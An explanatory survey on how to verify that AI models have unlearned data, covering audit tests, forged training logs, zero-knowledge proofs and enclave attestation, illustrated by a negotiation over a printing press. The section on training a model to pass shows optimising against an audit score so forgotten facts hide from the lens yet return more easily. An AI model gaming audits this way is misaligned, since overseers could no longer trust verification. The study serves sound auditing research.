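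Song and colleagues checked whether a reading like this could be an artefact of the lens. They found no such signal for authors the model had never seen, and refitting the lens after unlearning made little difference. They also compared their scores with a measure that doesn't involve reading words. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes this measure, which copies activations from the unlearned model into the original and tests whether the original can still complete the forgotten fact. If it can, the copied activations still carried the fact. Repeating the test with activations from the twin shows how badly the original does when the fact really is missing. The resulting score runs from 0 (intact) to 1 (as absent as in the twin). Models with higher J-Access scores tended to have lower patching scores, with a rank correlation of −0.72.

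Patching can find facts that the simpler logit lens misses. For one fact, the genre "historical fiction", the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80 and patching gave 0.21. Unlearning had apparently changed how the model encoded the fact, but the original model's later layers could still decode it.

But internal measures aren't always better than questions. Lee and colleagues tested 20 measures on 60 models, half of which had learned the facts. Given one model that had learned them and one that hadn't, patching would rank the pair correctly 97% of the time and the logit lens 93%. The best measure based on outputs would do so 95% of the time, but two other internal measures only 65% and 71%. One of these two compares the overall geometry of the activations, and the other compares how sensitive the weights are to the data. Both can change for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

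The J-Access score is useful to a verifier mostly for predicting whether the knowledge could come back. Song and colleagues briefly trained some of the models on a few of the forgotten authors, then asked about the others. Models with higher scores recovered in fewer training steps (a rank correlation of −0.70) and recovered somewhat more (+0.35). Among models that had already passed the standard test of forgetting, the correlation with the amount recovered was only +0.18. A verifier most needs an internal test for these models, since questions alone would expose many of the others.

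The score could not predict which facts would return. When one fact had come back and another hadn't, the version of the score the researchers committed to in advance correctly distinguished them 50.4% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The researchers suspect that unlearning mostly blocks a shared route to all the facts, so training on a few of them reopens the route for the rest. If so, the seller of the press could learn that a model tends to recover what it has unlearned, but not whether it would recover the 74,000 figure.

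### Suppression and deletion

In *suppression*, the model no longer states the information but still holds it in recoverable form. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to tell suppression from deletion by putting pieces of the original model's activations back. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable. The experiment ran as follows:

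1. Find the features that are most specific to the forgotten class, such as 20 features for birds. Switching these off in the original model cut its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and barely affected other classes.
2. Run the original and unlearned models on the same bird photos.
3. In the unlearned model, push those features towards their values in the original.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the model recognises birds again, the researchers conclude that unlearning only suppressed them.

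Eight of twelve unlearning methods produced models whose accuracy on the forgotten class rose above 80% after restoration in at least one layer. The same eight did so on both image collections. For a method that trains on random labels, accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 100%. Accuracy stayed at 0% throughout for a method that resets whole layers.

One of the eight was retraining without the forgotten class, which went from 0% to 99.6% on birds. Jang and colleagues started from a model pretrained on a huge general image collection, and retraining repeated only the later stage. They conclude that features from pretraining survive. They may well be right, but then a company could leave out every photo it had promised to leave out and still fail.

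The restoration itself is rather forceful. The researchers set each feature to

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

If a feature has the value 5 in the original model and 1 in the unlearned one, its new value is 41, about eight times the original value. So a successful restoration shows that the later layers can still use a strong bird signal. It is weaker evidence that the unlearned model can produce that signal by itself.

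Whether a model is judged to have forgotten something can depend on the test. Representation Unlearning Verification accepted about 99% of the models made to forget a CIFAR-10 class with SCRUB or SalUn, two common unlearning methods, and counted this as success. Jang and colleagues restored accuracy on birds to 100% after SCRUB and 96% after SalUn, and counted both as suppression. The two studies used different kinds of network, but the first also tested whether the activations had changed, while the second tested whether the later layers still worked.

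It is also risky to assume that the features associated with a topic hold the model's knowledge of it. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a language model to suppress the features most active on hacking texts. Its accuracy on multiple-choice hacking questions fell from 43% to 27%, close to the 25% it would get by guessing. But when asked for written answers, it returned nothing to 91 of 100 prompts. Suppressing random directions in the activations instead left 90 unanswered. A verifier who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model had forgotten the material, when it had mostly stopped giving written answers.

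### Training a model to pass

All these results come from models that nobody had trained to pass the test. Song and colleagues checked what happens when a model is trained to pass by adding a penalty for a high J-Access score to the unlearning process, with three training runs at each setting. The table shows the results alongside two versions of GradDiff, a standard unlearning method, chosen for comparison because one had a high patching score and the other a low one. The last column gives the rate at which forgotten facts returned after further training on other authors.

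| Model | J-Access (lower looks better) | Patching score (higher is better) | Facts that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| GradDiff, high patching score | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| GradDiff, low patching score | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |

The penalty improved the audit score while recovery got worse. The patching score hardly moved, which suggests that the model had learned to keep the names without the lens detecting them. The experiment shows that a better audit score can stop being evidence of forgetting. It doesn't show that a model can drive its score to zero without losing anything, because the effect is modest and the penalty also somewhat damaged the model's general ability.

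A holder that knows the formula for any published internal test can train its model to score well on it. Tiwary and colleagues treat this as an advantage. They train models to widen the gap that their audit measures between the original and unlearned models, until it reaches a fixed target. For three methods that had failed their audit, this raised the score by more than 0.30 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After such training, a high score mainly shows that the training worked, and is little evidence of whether the company could still recover the data.

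A holder can also weaken a test without meaning to. If engineers produce fifty unlearned versions and release the one with the best audit score, they have optimised for the score, though less strongly than if they had trained on it. Lee and colleagues recommend using their patching score to choose between settings, which is sensible for developers but makes the score less informative to an outside verifier. The verifier would do better to use a measure that played no part in building or choosing the model, and to withhold some details of the test until the holder has submitted the model. Zhou and colleagues withhold the control photos and the pass mark in this way.

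### Why a holder might refuse

Inspection requires the model's holder to share its weights or activations. A company's weights are among its most valuable assets, and anyone who receives them can copy them. Activations reveal less, but they can still expose what a user typed. TruVRF avoids the problem by assuming a contract that requires an AI company to give its data supplier a copy of the model before and after unlearning. TruVRF argues that this doesn't compromise privacy, since the supplier already has the data. That is true only if the model learned nothing private from anyone else.

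The verifier also has to know what the model should have forgotten, because it needs the deleted photos or the authors' names to run the tests. The seller of the press already knows its own price, but a regulator checking thousands of deletion requests would have to collect the data that people wanted deleted.

Most of these tests also need the original model, so a company has to keep that model, which still contains the data, until the check is over. A careful company might otherwise destroy it straight away. TruVRF's check for individual photos is an exception, since it needs only the unlearned model and some comparison photos. J-Access and patching also use the twin to set their scales. Without a twin, Lee and colleagues could still rank unlearned models in almost the same order, but a single model's score no longer showed how close that model was to one that had never learned the facts.

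In the press negotiation, the buyer's firm may not be able to grant access to its model's internals. Many firms rent their models from an AI company and see only the answers, so the seller's agent would need the cooperation of that company, which has no stake in the sale.

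## The case for proving that a deletion procedure was run

An AI company that refuses to show anyone its weights might still agree to prove how it produced them. On this view, a finished model is poor evidence of its own history, so the holder and the verifier should agree on a deletion procedure in advance, and the holder should prove that it ran the procedure. Cryptography lets the holder do this without revealing the model or anybody's data. The verifier doesn't have to supply a comparison model that never saw the data or think of good questions to ask. But the proof's usefulness depends on how well the agreed procedure removes the information.

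### Retraining and sharding

The safest choice is exact unlearning, which means retraining the model without the item. The same process would produce a model that had never seen the item, so nobody has to measure how close the two are. But if training costs one million euros, every deletion costs nearly another million.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a form of retraining that takes less computation. According to *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022), the company splits its data into shards and trains a separate model on each. To answer a question, it combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. A deleted item has influenced only one model, so the company retrains only that model.

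With ten equal shards, training each model costs about 100,000 euros, and so does a deletion. Slicing saves a little more. Suppose the company divides each shard into four slices and trains in stages, first on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, saving the model after each stage. If the cost of a stage grows with the number of slices it uses, the four stages cost 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 euros. To delete an item from slice 3, the company returns to the model saved after the second stage and repeats the last two stages, for 70,000 euros. Averaged over the four slices, a deletion costs (100,000 + 90,000 + 70,000 + 40,000) / 4, or 75,000 euros.

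The advantage shrinks when many people ask at once. If a company with ten shards handles k requests together, and the items lie in random shards, the expected number of shards it must retrain is

10 × (1 − 0.9^k)

Ten requests affect 6.5 shards on average, which costs about 650,000 euros without slicing. Thirty requests affect 9.6 shards, so the company might as well retrain everything. Weng and colleagues cite speed-ups of 2.45 to 4.63 times over retraining from scratch. Sharding can also make the system less accurate, because each model learns from only a tenth of the data.

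*Certified removal* takes even less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The company adjusts the existing model using a method with a proven limit on how far the result can differ from a retrained model, usually stated in the (ε, δ) form. In the version Guo and colleagues published in 2020, the adjustment is a single calculated step, and random noise added during training hides the small error that the step leaves.

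But the guarantee holds only if the company runs the method properly, and it could issue the certificate without doing so. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to Guo's certificates. Retraining has the same weakness, since a company can say it retrained when it didn't.

### Can the same weights come from different data?

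Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a verifier can't tell whether a model has forgotten an item by examining its weights, because the same weights can arise from training with or without that item.

Their argument starts from how neural networks learn. At each step the company picks a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which shows how the weights would have to change to reduce the model's error on that example. It then applies the average:

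new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

Since only the average gradient counts, two examples with gradients of 2 and 4 have the same effect as two with gradients of 1 and 5. A company could therefore look for a batch that excludes the deleted item but produces the same step as the batch that included it. If it finds one for every step that used the item, the finished weights could have come from data without the item. Under a definition based only on the weights, the item would then count as unlearned, even though the company never changed the model.

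A company can fake a training log in the same way. Suppose it must hand over a log with the saved model and the batch for every step. The verifier repeats each step and accepts the log if the results agree within a small tolerance, which allows for differences in how computers round numbers. A company that never retrained could take its original log, replace every batch that contained the deleted item, and present the result as a record of retraining. Small errors from the replacements don't accumulate, because the verifier starts each step from the saved model in the log.

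Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They drew many random batches from the remaining images and kept the one whose step came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the logged ones by about 0.000001. When they used only a sixtieth of the dataset, the difference was still below 0.0001.

Large batches make forging easier because their averages vary less. If σ² is the total variance of the step that a single example would produce, the probability that a batch of b examples produces a step at least ε away from the mean is at most

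σ² / (b × ε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000. Two large batches from the same source therefore tend to produce nearly the same step, even if they share no examples. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. A company can credibly claim to have run a particular algorithm if outsiders can audit the claim.

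Their theorem shows only that almost any dataset is part of some larger dataset that a company could forge, if it can choose the batch size and collect unlimited new data. It doesn't show that a particular company could forge the log it has, and it covers only forgeries within some tolerance, however small. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, cite a 2023 result by Baluta and colleagues that exact forgery is infeasible under certain conditions. Thudi and colleagues call their experiment an initial result and accept that a different way of checking logs might catch the forgery.

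Weights can still be useful evidence. Suppose a model recites a 20-digit password that the company says it deleted. Some strange sequence of other examples might have taught it those digits, but honest random training would almost never do so. The twin standard compares probabilities across many training runs, and weights that are possible with or without an item can be far more likely with it. Thudi and colleagues reply that a company could also change how often it picks each batch until the probabilities match. That is possible in principle, but the company would no longer be sampling honestly, and a verifier would need evidence about the procedure to find out. The argument is therefore a good reason to ask for such evidence, but tests of a model's internals can still catch a company that has kept the information.

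### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A *commitment* is a short code that the company publishes to fix its dataset without revealing it. If the company later swaps the dataset, the code won't match. A hash function can produce such codes. It turns data of any length into a code of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two datasets with the same code. The code hides the data only if the data is hard to guess. If a code stood for a price between 50,000 and 90,000 euros, anyone could hash all 40,000 or so possibilities and find the match, so the company would have to add random digits to the price before hashing it.

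A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. You then say whether the balls were swapped. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and you would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After enough correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ but hasn't learned what colour either ball is.

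To prove something about training, the company translates the whole computation into equations that only a correct run can satisfy. It then proves that it knows hidden values, including the data and the weights, that satisfy all the equations and match its published commitments. This takes a lot of computation, because even a small model requires millions of equations.

### A list of deletions that can only grow

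Eisenhofer and colleagues combined these tools into a protocol for unlearning:

1. The company and its users agree on a training procedure and an unlearning procedure. The company commits to a starting model, an empty dataset and an empty list of deletions.
2. Users send data. The company gives each record a unique identifier, trains the model and publishes new commitments. It proves that it ran the agreed training on the new records and that none of them is on the deletion list.
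3. A user asks for a deletion. The company takes the record out of the dataset, adds its hash to the deletion list and runs the agreed unlearning procedure. It publishes new commitments and proves that it made these changes correctly.
4. The company shows the user that the record's hash is on the deletion list. Because the proofs guarantee that no record is in both the list and the dataset, the user knows that the record is not in the dataset.
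5. The company supplies the same kind of proof with every later update. The users, or an auditor they trust, keep checking that the deletion list has lost nothing and that no deleted record has returned.

The later steps depend on the proof of training in step 2. Without it, a company could correctly run the deletion procedure on a model that had never contained the record.

The deletion list is a hash chain. If it contains the hashed records A, B and C, the company computes

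h1 = Hash(A)

h2 = Hash(h1, B)

h3 = Hash(h2, C)

and publishes h3. The user who owned B receives h1 and C, recomputes h3 and compares it with the published value. The company can append another record by hashing it together with h3, but it can't drop B without changing the result. Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that a company that puts a deleted record back and still passes every check must have broken either the hash function or the proof system.

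The protocol was built for very small models. In the table, each of the 100 training records contains ten numbers, and training goes through the data three times.

| What the company proves | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training a linear regression | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Deleting 10 records from it by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Deleting them by subtracting their recorded updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
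| Deleting them by training the model to do worse on them | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training a neural network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

Retraining takes the longest to prove, but it is the only exact method of the three. Subtracting a record's updates, for example, doesn't remove the record's effect on later updates. Companies may well prefer procedures that are quicker to prove, and a poor procedure leaves some of the information in the model even when the proof that it was run is valid.

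### Who chooses the batches

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest provider can pass both planted-pattern tests and checks that replay its retraining, while its model keeps what it learned from the supposedly deleted data. Forged logs exploit the error that replay checks allow, and an exact proof of each training step removes that allowance. But a provider that picks its own batches could still retrain on ones chosen to imitate the deleted data, and every step would be correct. Using the whole dataset at every step removes that choice, but is impractical for large datasets.

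Weng and colleagues designed their system before this finding. It is meant to stop forged logs, and it relies on hardware instead of zero-knowledge proofs. An *enclave* is an area of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The processor can sign a statement, called an *attestation*, identifying the program running inside. The company runs SISA in an enclave. Before any deletion, it proves that the model learned from the user's data. Afterwards, it proves that it retrained the affected models correctly and that new predictions come from the retrained models. This second proof also addresses a much simpler fraud, in which a company deletes data from one copy of a model and keeps answering customers from another.

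An enclave avoids the heavy mathematics, but its memory is limited. A widely used version of Intel's technology left only about 94 megabytes for programs, and a newer release left 188. Weng and colleagues therefore store the data and models outside the enclave, which checks them for tampering when it loads them. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The design doesn't protect against attackers who steal the enclave's secret keys by observing side effects of its work, such as its pattern of memory use.

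Wang and colleagues argue that neither of these protocols resists forging, because the company still chooses the batches. This may be too harsh on Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol. Wang and colleagues describe it as limited to training on the whole dataset at once, although the original experiments used batches of a single record. The protocol also allows the parties to fix the random seed that determines the batches in advance, which would leave the company little room to choose. But if the company runs the setup itself, which the protocol also allows, it can pick the seed and regain some control.

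zkUnlearner takes away this control with a verifiable random function, which produces a random-looking number and a proof that the number came from a registered key and a given input. These numbers select the batches. With 1,024 records, one deletion and batches of ten, a company that chose freely could search through about 3.3 × 10^23 batches for a good forgery. Verifiable randomness leaves it with 103 batches in each pass through the data. This works only if the company can't try out different keys or inputs until it likes the result. Wang and colleagues show that forging becomes far less likely, but leave open how likely an approximate forgery remains.

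Random batches don't help when another record has almost the same effect on the model as the deleted one. zkUnlearner therefore also requires the company to prove, for each record in a batch, whether its gradient lies within a set distance of the deleted record's gradient. This detects near-copies, but it is unclear what should happen to them. If a broker independently told the printing firm that the seller would accept 74,000, the broker's message might be flagged. The seller has no obvious right to have that message deleted, and people could abuse such a right to remove other people's data.

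The protocol also handles deletion differently. It never takes a record out of the committed dataset. Instead, each record i has a bit b_i, which is 1 if the model may learn from the record and 0 if it may not:

average gradient = Σ (b_i × gradient_i) / Σ b_i

In each new round, the company has to multiply the requested bits by the previous ones. If the bits for four records were 1, 1, 0, 1 and the company now submits 1, 0, 1, 1, the result is 1, 0, 0, 1, so the third record stays deleted. Outsiders see only a commitment to the bits, which hides how many records people have deleted and which ones. A similar method can mask part of a record, such as the pixels that show a face. As described, however, the company seems to need the deleted records to produce later proofs. That is acceptable if the aim is only to keep the records from influencing the model, but it fits poorly with a request for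 erasure.

Wang and colleagues timed one training step on 50 examples, for a neural network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. The proof took 0.94 seconds to produce and 0.2 seconds to check, and was 192 bytes long. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so proving 10,000 steps would take about 2.6 hours, even for this network of a few dozen weights.

### Larger models

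Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, got much further by proving less. In their setting, the AI company is the verifier and its customers' phones are the holders. The company sends out a model, each phone trains it further on its owner's private data, and the company later wants every phone to remove something from the original training data. The company can't see the customized models, and it doesn't want to send the deleted data to the phones. Unlearning takes three steps:

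1. The company estimates how much the original model's error on the deleted data would rise if it set each weight to zero. It publishes a list of the weights with the largest effect, about 4% of those in certain layers.
2. The phone sets these weights to zero and adjusts the others to preserve the model's performance on the owner's data as far as possible.
3. The phone proves that the listed weights are zero and that its adjustment solves an agreed set of equations.

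The phone only has to prove that the adjustment is correct, not how it found it, and it can do this without repeating any training inside the proof. For ViT-B/16, an image classifier with about 86 million weights, producing the proof took about two hours on a server and checking it took ten minutes. The proof was about 400 megabytes. Maheri and colleagues estimate that proving a full retraining of the same model would take 25 million hours, or nearly 2,900 years.

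The unlearned model's accuracy on the kind of images it was meant to forget fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, close to a retrained model's 50.1%. A membership inference test scored 50.2 after unlearning, where 50 is chance, but it had scored only 54.0 before, so there was little to detect. Maheri and colleagues also tried the unlearning method on OPT-125M, a 125-million-weight language model. Its accuracy on the data to be forgotten fell to 61.8%, close to the retrained model's 61.5%, but it had started at only 65.3%. The two-hour figure applies to the image model.

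The proof became practical to compute because the procedure is approximate. Setting weights to zero may remove less than one might infer from these accuracy figures, and in the experiments by Ribero and colleagues, the three-sample test rejected a simpler pruning method every time. Maheri and colleagues say that their proof covers the procedure and only experiments can show how well the model has forgotten. A verifier who accepts such a proof therefore still needs the behavioural or internal tests that exact retraining would have made unnecessary.

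### What the proofs leave out

Exact retraining can put other people's data at risk, even when it is perfectly proven. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that, for some tasks, imitating perfect retraining lets an attacker reconstruct data that nobody asked to delete. For example, three people earn 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 euros, and an attacker adds invented salaries of 60,000 and 70,000. A company publishes the median, which is 50,000. The attacker then has the two invented records deleted, and the company recalculates the median exactly. It is now 40,000, so the attacker has seen two real salaries instead of one.

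A company can also bring a deleted record back under a different name. Eisenhofer and colleagues identify each record by its owner as well as its content, so a company could invent a user who submits the same data. A public log of all additions might expose this, but the invented user would be hard to distinguish from an honest one who happens to have the same data.

More seriously, all of these proofs cover only the dataset and model that the company committed to. It could copy a record before deleting it, or keep the old model on another disk, and every proof would still be valid. Maheri and colleagues acknowledge that a phone may archive its earlier model. They promise only that later predictions come from the unlearned model, and somebody must enforce this by demanding a proof with each prediction. Eisenhofer and colleagues likewise leave it to other protocols to prove which model produced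 a prediction.

The training data may not be the main concern for the seller of the press, since the buyer's agent could still read the 74,000 in a saved conversation. An enclave could also run the agent's message store and attest to deletions there, but the attestation would not cover a copy that had already left the enclave.

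## The case for agents built so that they cannot keep what they learn

An agent can't retain a secret after a negotiation if it never had anywhere to store it. The buyer's agent could start up inside an enclave with no place to save notes, learn the 74,000-euro figure, bargain, and send out either a price or "no deal". The enclave would then shut down, and everything the agent had read would be lost. This is *non-retention*, a promise not to store information after a task is done, rather than to delete it later.

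On this view, the seller's agent checks the enclosure instead of having to examine the other agent's memory. It can do this before it reveals the figure, while it can still refuse. Behavioural tests, internal inspection and proofs of deletion all come after the holder has had the information in its own systems.

### Arrow's information paradox

Buyers that can forget what they have seen could help with a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, long before anyone could build such buyers. A buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. If sellers respond by hiding their information, buyers offer only an average price, and the sellers with the best information leave the market.

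An AI agent might escape the paradox, because software can erase what the agent has read. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this idea in a simulated marketplace called the Information Bazaar. A buyer's agent posts a question and a budget. Sellers' agents reply with the full text of passages drawn from a set of 725 research papers, and a price for each passage. The buyer's agent reads the most relevant passages and pays for the ones it wants, and the software erases the rest from its memory.

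Reading before paying led to better purchases. In one experiment, a language model chose among three passages, only one of which was sure to answer the question. GPT-4 bought that passage alone about 17% more often when it could read all three than when it saw only titles. In another experiment, agents that bought based on titles stopped getting better answers after spending about 50 credits.

Nobody in the bazaar has to prove that an agent forgot, because Rahaman and colleagues run the whole market and their program enforces the forgetting. A real seller would have to rely on a stranger's server to do this. Isolation also has a drawback for the buyer. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) points out that the agent can lack related facts its owner knows. An agent that starts the talks about the press with an empty memory may not know that the firm turned down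 a similar machine last year because it kept jamming.

### A sealed negotiation

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, put an enclave in place of the trusted marketplace. They start with a model of what goes wrong without one. An inventor has an idea worth V with an investor's backing, and shows the investor a part of it worth D. Alone, the inventor can realise only a fraction α of whatever is still secret. If the investor pays a price P for what it has seen, the two sides get

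inventor: P + α × (V − D)

investor: D − P

If the investor uses the idea without paying, they get

inventor: α × (V − D)

investor: D

The investor is better off by P if it doesn't pay, so it doesn't. The inventor foresees this and shows nothing.

Suppose the invention is worth 10 million euros with backing and the inventor could make 3 million without it, so α is 0.3. The table gives the results in millions of euros.

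| What happens | Inventor gets | Investor gets |
|---|---|---|
| The inventor shows nothing | 3 | 0 |
| The inventor shows half, and the investor takes it | 1.5 | 5 |
| The inventor shows everything, and the investor takes it | 0 | 10 |
| Their agents negotiate in an enclave | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Without the enclave, the inventor does best by keeping quiet, and 7 million euros of possible value is lost. The model is bleaker than most real cases, since the investor has no reputation to protect and the inventor has no patent. With the enclave, the negotiation runs as follows:

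1. Each side sends an agent into the enclave. If either side refuses, both are back in the first model.
2. The investor gives its agent a spending limit, and the inventor gives its agent the invention.
3. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain.
4. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
5. If either agent walks away, or an agreed time runs out, the enclave deletes the session and stops.

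Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the value the deal adds equally. Here it adds 10 − 3 = 7 million, so each side is 3.5 million better off than with no deal, and the price is 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 million. In general, the inventor's share is (1 + α) / 2. Real agents will make mistakes, but the spending limit caps what the investor can lose, and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low.

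Even a perfect enclave reveals its result, which can be informative. If the printing firm's agent has a limit of 70,000 euros and the enclave reports "no deal", the firm learns that the seller wants more than 70,000. It could then raise its limit by 1,000 euros at a time until it bought the press for about the seller's lowest price. The seller's agent would have to cap the number of rounds, even though no round reveals that price itself.

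Enclaves can also fail, so Stephenson and colleagues estimate how valuable a secret they could protect. They propose splitting the secret among five cloud providers so that any three could reassemble it. If k providers collude, they share its value V. With probability p_k they are caught, and each pays a penalty C. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

(1 − p_k) × V / k ≤ p_k × C

With three colluding providers, a 4.4% chance of detection and a penalty of 7.5 billion dollars each, the limit is a secret worth about 1 billion dollars. If a single provider held the whole secret, the assumed chance of detecting one breach would be 0.5%, and the limit would fall to about 38 million dollars.

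These inputs are guesses, but the formula is also useful for smaller cases. Suppose the printing firm runs the enclave itself and would lose 1 million euros if caught breaking in. At the same 0.5%, the limit is about 5,000 euros, but the seller has up to 16,000 euros at stake.

### Forgetting where others can see it

Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have seen and done. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, drop that assumption and give players an imaginary pill. A player who takes it can no longer tell certain pasts apart, such as one where the seller named 74,000 and one where it named 80,000. The player still knows it took the pill, and the other players see it do so.

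In one of their games, which they credit to Wei Dai, a pharmacist sells to the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at some amount between 0 and 1, the same on both days, and to the pharmacist every amount is equally likely. A pharmacist who remembers the first day can use a purchase as a sign that the customer will pay more. In equilibrium, the price is 0.30 on the first day, then 0.60 if the customer bought and 0.30 if not. A customer who values the product at 0.55 has nothing to gain by buying early, because the price would then rise out of reach, and so waits. Only customers with a value of at least 0.60 buy on both days, and the pharmacist earns on average

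0.4 × (0.30 + 0.60) + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.45

If the pharmacist takes the pill overnight, a purchase gives away nothing that anyone can use the next day. The best price is then 0.50 on both days, and half of all customers buy twice:

0.5 × (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50

The customer with a value of 0.55, who turned down 0.30 before, now buys on the first day at 0.50. That customer no longer hides their interest, because showing it no longer puts them at a disadvantage. This works only if customers can see that the pharmacist forgets, since a pharmacist who forgot in secret would face the same cautious customers as one who remembered.

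On the same figures, however, customers' average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25 when the pharmacist forgets, so they would rather deal with one who remembers. In another of the games, a buyer haggling over a rug visibly keeps forgetting how long the negotiation has lasted. The seller can't build a reputation for stubbornness with someone who forgets it, and accepts 4,000 dollars for a rug advertised at 10,000. Some parties may therefore want verifiable forgetting so that they can bargain harder.

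### How attestation works

In these games everyone simply sees the player take the pill. Between two companies' servers, the nearest equivalent is attestation. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how it works on AMD's server processors. AMD's enclave is a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that the operator of the server never holds. If the buyer's agent ran in one, the seller's agent could check it like this:

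1. While the server loads the program, a small security processor on the same chip measures it. It adds each block of memory and its address to a hash chain, like the one Eisenhofer and colleagues use for deleted records. The final hash, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters a single byte or loads the blocks in a different order.
2. The seller's agent sends a random number. The program creates an encryption key for the conversation and asks the security processor for a report.
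3. The report contains the measurement, the versions of the chip's internal software, some security settings and 64 bytes that the program chooses. Here the program uses a hash of the random number and its public key.
4. The security processor signs the report with a key that it derives from secrets built into that particular chip.
5. The seller's agent gets the chip's certificate from AMD, checks that it leads back to AMD's root key and that AMD hasn't revoked it, and then checks the signature.
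6. It compares the measurement with that of the agreed program. It also makes sure that debugging is off, that the chip's software is recent enough and that the 64 bytes are the right ones.
7. It encrypts the 74,000 with the program's key and sends it.

The random number stops the firm from presenting an old report. The key ties the report to the conversation, so the firm can't show a genuine enclave to the seller's agent and then read the figure on another machine.

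The sixth step takes the most preparation. To know which measurement to expect, someone must build the program from its source code and get exactly the same bytes as the firm. A date stamp in one file can change the result. Ordinary software can do all of this checking, though a language model may still misjudge how much a valid report proves.

The language model also has to run inside the enclosure. If the buyer's agent sends its text to an AI company's ordinary servers, the first request sends the figure outside the enclosure. Some of NVIDIA's AI chips offer similar protection, and Schlegel and Sun cite a benchmark in which this protection slowed language models by at most 7%.

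### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs a large service built this way for requests that need a bigger model than an iPhone or Mac can hold. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 document in which Apple introduced the service, a server uses a person's data only to answer the request and deletes the data after sending the answer. Apple's staff can never see the data.

Several design choices support this. The servers have no remote login or general logging system, and the only logs that can leave them are of types Apple has specified and audited in advance. Each restart replaces the disk's encryption keys, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. The software also regularly discards and recreates the memory areas that handle user data, in case any data was left there by mistake.

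Outsiders can check much of this. Apple publishes the measurement of every version of the server software in a public log that nobody can alter without being noticed, and a phone sends data only to a server whose attestation matches an entry. Researchers can download the software, run it on a Mac in a simulated server, read some of the source code and claim rewards for finding faults. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to release the software after logging it, so a phone may rely on a version that no outsider has examined. But Apple can't later show researchers a different version, because that version's measurement wouldn't match the log.

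Outsiders cannot observe the deletion of a particular request. They can establish what the software does and that a server has attested to running it, but beyond that they rely on Apple's chips and how Apple handles them. Apple photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks at the data centre. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares the servers.

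Whether Apple can keep its promise to leave no trace of the data also depends on how it uses the data. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment, accepts that a server can answer questions without keeping the data. If Apple used the data for training, the model would retain some of it, and leaving no trace would probably be impossible. Apple's description mentions only answering requests.

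In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple still controls the software and keeps a public-style, tamper-evident ledger of the hardware. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation must rely on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview. Its own data centres continue to run the service in parallel (InfoQ, 2026).

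### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid report establishes only which program started. If the agreed program copies each conversation to a log on another server, the chip will still sign the report. Before the seller's agent relies on non-retention, it or somebody it trusts has to read the code and find every way data can leave the enclosure, including network connections, disk writes and error messages. An AI agent tends to have many of these. If the buyer's agent searches the web for "used press under 74,000 euros" during the talks, the search company receives the figure.

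The measurement also covers only what the server loads at the start. AMD's security processor doesn't measure files the program later reads from disk or code it downloads. Two agents with the same measurement could therefore behave quite differently if they fetch their instructions after starting, unless the measured program checks what it fetches.

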